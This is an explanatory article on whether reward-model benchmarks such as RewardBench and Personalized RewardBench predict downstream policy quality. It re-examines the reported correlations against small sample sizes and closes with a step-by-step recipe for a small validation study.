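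The row with three styles follows RM-Bench. The row's nine pairs come from only two underlying solutions, so they add less information than nine pairs of different solutions. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper from the same group, also found that comparing one correct solution with several wrong ones predicted policy results better than RewardBench's pairs did.

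Kim and colleagues report that $\gamma$ itself predicts downstream performance well. Part of this agreement is expected, because they measured $\gamma$ by best-of-n selection on the same 500 problems they used for one of the best-of-64 tests. The agreement with PPO results ($r^2$ above 0.7) and with best-of-64 results on a separate Chinese examination is better evidence.

Kim and colleagues also found that the pools closest to $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One pool reached an $r^2$ above 0.83 with PPO, while another that tracked $\gamma$ more closely reached only 0.74. They connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. But the PPO tests used only nine or ten reward models per policy, too few to establish such a small difference. They also offer a simpler explanation, arguing that PPO depends more on a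 stable learning signal than on a strictly correct ranking. The strict rule in the bottom row, which tests whether a reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, suits best-of-n selection instead.

Their design had mixed success on other subjects. On code, across nine reward models, it predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was just above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9.

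### Nine leading reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had people judge the final policies, which none of the experiments above did. It tested nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the responses, and the researchers paired its top choice with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which response.

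The table compares each policy's Arena score with two of the benchmark's measures. Accuracy is the share of earlier human votes that the reward model predicted correctly. Spearman's rho compares the reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the ranking from human votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rho over 20 language models | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
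| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. A 44-point lead on the Arena scale means winning about 56% of votes, so the whole range of scores is modest.

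In the table, the Pearson correlation with Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for rho. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks the 20 language models best but has the lowest accuracy, and its policy has one of the lowest Arena scores. Kendall's tau over the 20 models also barely predicted downstream performance.

The problem is what is being ranked, not the use of Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, both coefficients predicted the outcome about as well as accuracy did, because they measured agreement about responses to the same prompt. Here they measure agreement about language models, and averaging over thousands of responses hides the errors on individual pairs that affect training.

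The benchmark's strongest predictors combined several prompt categories, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics. The researchers standardised each category's scores and took a low quantile across categories instead of the average. When they measured accuracy, this low quantile had a correlation of 0.80 with the Arena scores. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category, which is a reason to report the worst stratum's score.

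These high correlations are uncertain, partly because they come from only nine reward models. The paper's headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Removing the two Athene models from the table lowers the correlation for accuracy from 0.71 to 0.28. The researchers also tested many predictors, including 49 on the human votes alone (seven measures in each of seven categories). With nine reward models, the best of 49 independent measures would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance, even if none were related to the outcome. The real measures overlap, so the highest correlation expected by chance is lower, but someone still needs to confirm the best measures on new reward models.

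The test also provides little evidence about overoptimisation. In this version of DPO, each reward model scores one fixed set of responses, so the policy cannot search for new responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The paper cautions that a reward model may need different qualities to work well with PPO.

### A strong correlation that disappears near the top

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. Their test used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Stronger policies were correct too often to show much difference between reward models. The correlation therefore applies to a case where both the reward models and the responses vary widely.

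PPO gave a different result. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine were at least decent, and were built on Tulu models and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Three others had the same background but very low benchmark scores, and some of these were trained on deliberately flipped preferences. The remaining five were either built on a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or trained on different prompts.

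Malik and colleagues publish the results for every reward model, so correlations can be worked out for any subset:

| Reward models compared | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO | RewardBench and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent and three very weak, all matched to the policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| The nine decent ones only | 0.71 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| The nine decent ones and the five mismatched ones | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.81 |

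The top and bottom rows use the same PPO runs, but someone could publish the top row as proof that these benchmarks predict PPO results, or the bottom row as proof that they mislead. Even the 0.71 for best-of-16 depends on one of the nine, and drops to 0.35 without it.

The middle row shows no real relation because the nine policies performed almost equally well. They scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although their reward models ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Two of these reward models had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That difference could come from chance alone, and it is two thirds of the range across all nine policies.

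Some overoptimisation may also go unnoticed because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model over a variety of training settings. A policy that peaked early and then collapsed would still get its peak score.

In the bottom row, the mismatched reward models cause the negative correlation. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on both benchmarks and were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection, but their PPO policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished model.

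### Why RewardBench failed among the leading models

In the nine-model DPO experiment, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The benchmark, the narrow range of the reward models, and chance could each have contributed.

There is good evidence that RewardBench has faults. In Kim and colleagues' test of 14 reward models, scores on its mathematics pairs predicted almost nothing about downstream performance. Developers had also been working to raise their RewardBench scores. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and the new benchmark agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suggest that developers may have tuned their models to RewardBench.

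The narrow range of scores also matters, because the researchers chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.87 with downstream results over a wide range of reward models, and the leading models' scores vary only a quarter as much. The usual correction for range restriction then lowers the expected correlation among the leading models to about 0.40. With nine reward models, a true correlation of 0.40 would come out negative about 15% of the time by chance.

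A mismatch between the reward model and the policy could also produce a negative correlation, as it did for PPO, but it doesn't explain these nine results well. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shares its lineage with the policy and produced no improvement, while InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from another family and produced the third-best policy.

Among leading models, it therefore seems likely that RewardBench scores are only weakly related to downstream performance, if at all, probably because of both the benchmark's faults and the narrow range of scores. The evidence that higher scores lead to worse policies is weak. RewardBench can still identify a broken reward model, as the top row of the PPO table shows, but it is not a good way to choose between two strong ones.

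### Six reward models for personal preferences

Some validation studies use even fewer reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one response that followed the user's known criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the responses met the criteria, giving the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. No reward model chose correctly on more than about 76% of pairs in any of the three subject areas.

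The main test did not include the user's profile in the reward models' input, so their accuracy above 50% must have come from something else. Ma and colleagues attribute it to overlap between personal criteria and general quality. The ratings are consistent with this, since raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

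Ma and colleagues criticise earlier validation studies, including those for RewardBench 2 and RMB (2024), for measuring policies with unrelated tests or generic judge prompts. RMB is a benchmark that takes its prompts from real chatbot conversations and its preferences from a judge. Ma and colleagues' own study uses a judge that is given each user's criteria. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy, by best-of-16 results and by PPO results, with a small policy of 0.5 billion parameters. Spearman's rho between benchmark accuracy and downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older sets of personal preferences, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

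The paper concludes that its benchmark strongly predicts downstream performance, but six reward models are too few to support that. A random ordering of six models would reach a rho of at least 0.37 about 25% of the time, and at least 0.26 about 33% of the time. The paper defends its rankings with narrow confidence intervals, each based on roughly 1,000 pairs. Those intervals show that the accuracy of these six models is well measured, but not that the relation between accuracy and downstream performance would hold for a seventh.

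Counting reward models instead of pairs gives these rough intervals for the main studies:

| Study | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Kim and colleagues, best pool for PPO | PPO | About 10 | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | DPO, human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
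| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The interval for the 113 reward models is too narrow because many of them are variants that Malik and colleagues trained from the same few base models. None of the intervals adjusts for picking the best of several pools or measures after seeing the results.

### Running a small validation

A developer can run a small validation for one policy and one use. Starting with best-of-n selection takes the least compute because it requires no policy training.

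1. Fix the policy, the method and the strength of optimisation. For best-of-n, this means the number of candidates. For reinforcement learning, it means the algorithm, the penalty for drifting and the length of training.
2. Collect at least ten reward models that could realistically be chosen. If there are too few, train variants with different data or base models, including some from the policy's own lineage. Add two or three trained on flipped labels to check that the test can detect a bad reward model, but leave them out of the main correlation.
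3. Choose the evaluation pool, one main measure and the weights for its strata. Write these down and score every reward model before looking at any downstream results.
4. Sample 16 responses from the policy to each of 300 new prompts, and let every reward model pick its favourite. Collect gold labels only for the responses that at least one reward model picked, plus one random response per prompt as a baseline. With ten reward models, this takes at most 3,300 labels. Each reward model's outcome is its average gain over the random response.
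5. If the reward model is for reinforcement learning, also train policies on three or four of the candidates with clearly different pool scores. Use the same settings for all of them and at least two random seeds for each. Measure gold quality at several checkpoints and report the whole curve, so that a late decline is visible.
6. Compute the correlation between pool score and best-of-n gain over the serious candidates, with an interval from resampling the reward models. Then leave out one reward model at a time to see whether the result depends on it. If the measured correlation is 0.80, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.95 with ten reward models and 0.62 to 0.90 with thirty. The three or four trained policies are too few for a correlation, but they can reveal a large reversal.
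7. Work out how much quality the developer would lose by simply taking the reward model with the highest pool score. In the nine-model DPO experiment, choosing by accuracy would have picked the reward model with the best policy. Choosing by rho over the 20 language models would have picked one whose policy scored 43 Arena points lower.

If two training runs with the same reward model differ as much as runs with different reward models, more evaluation on the pool won't identify the better reward model. The developer can then choose the cheapest or fastest one among those that passed, and spend the remaining budget on checking the policy's outputs.
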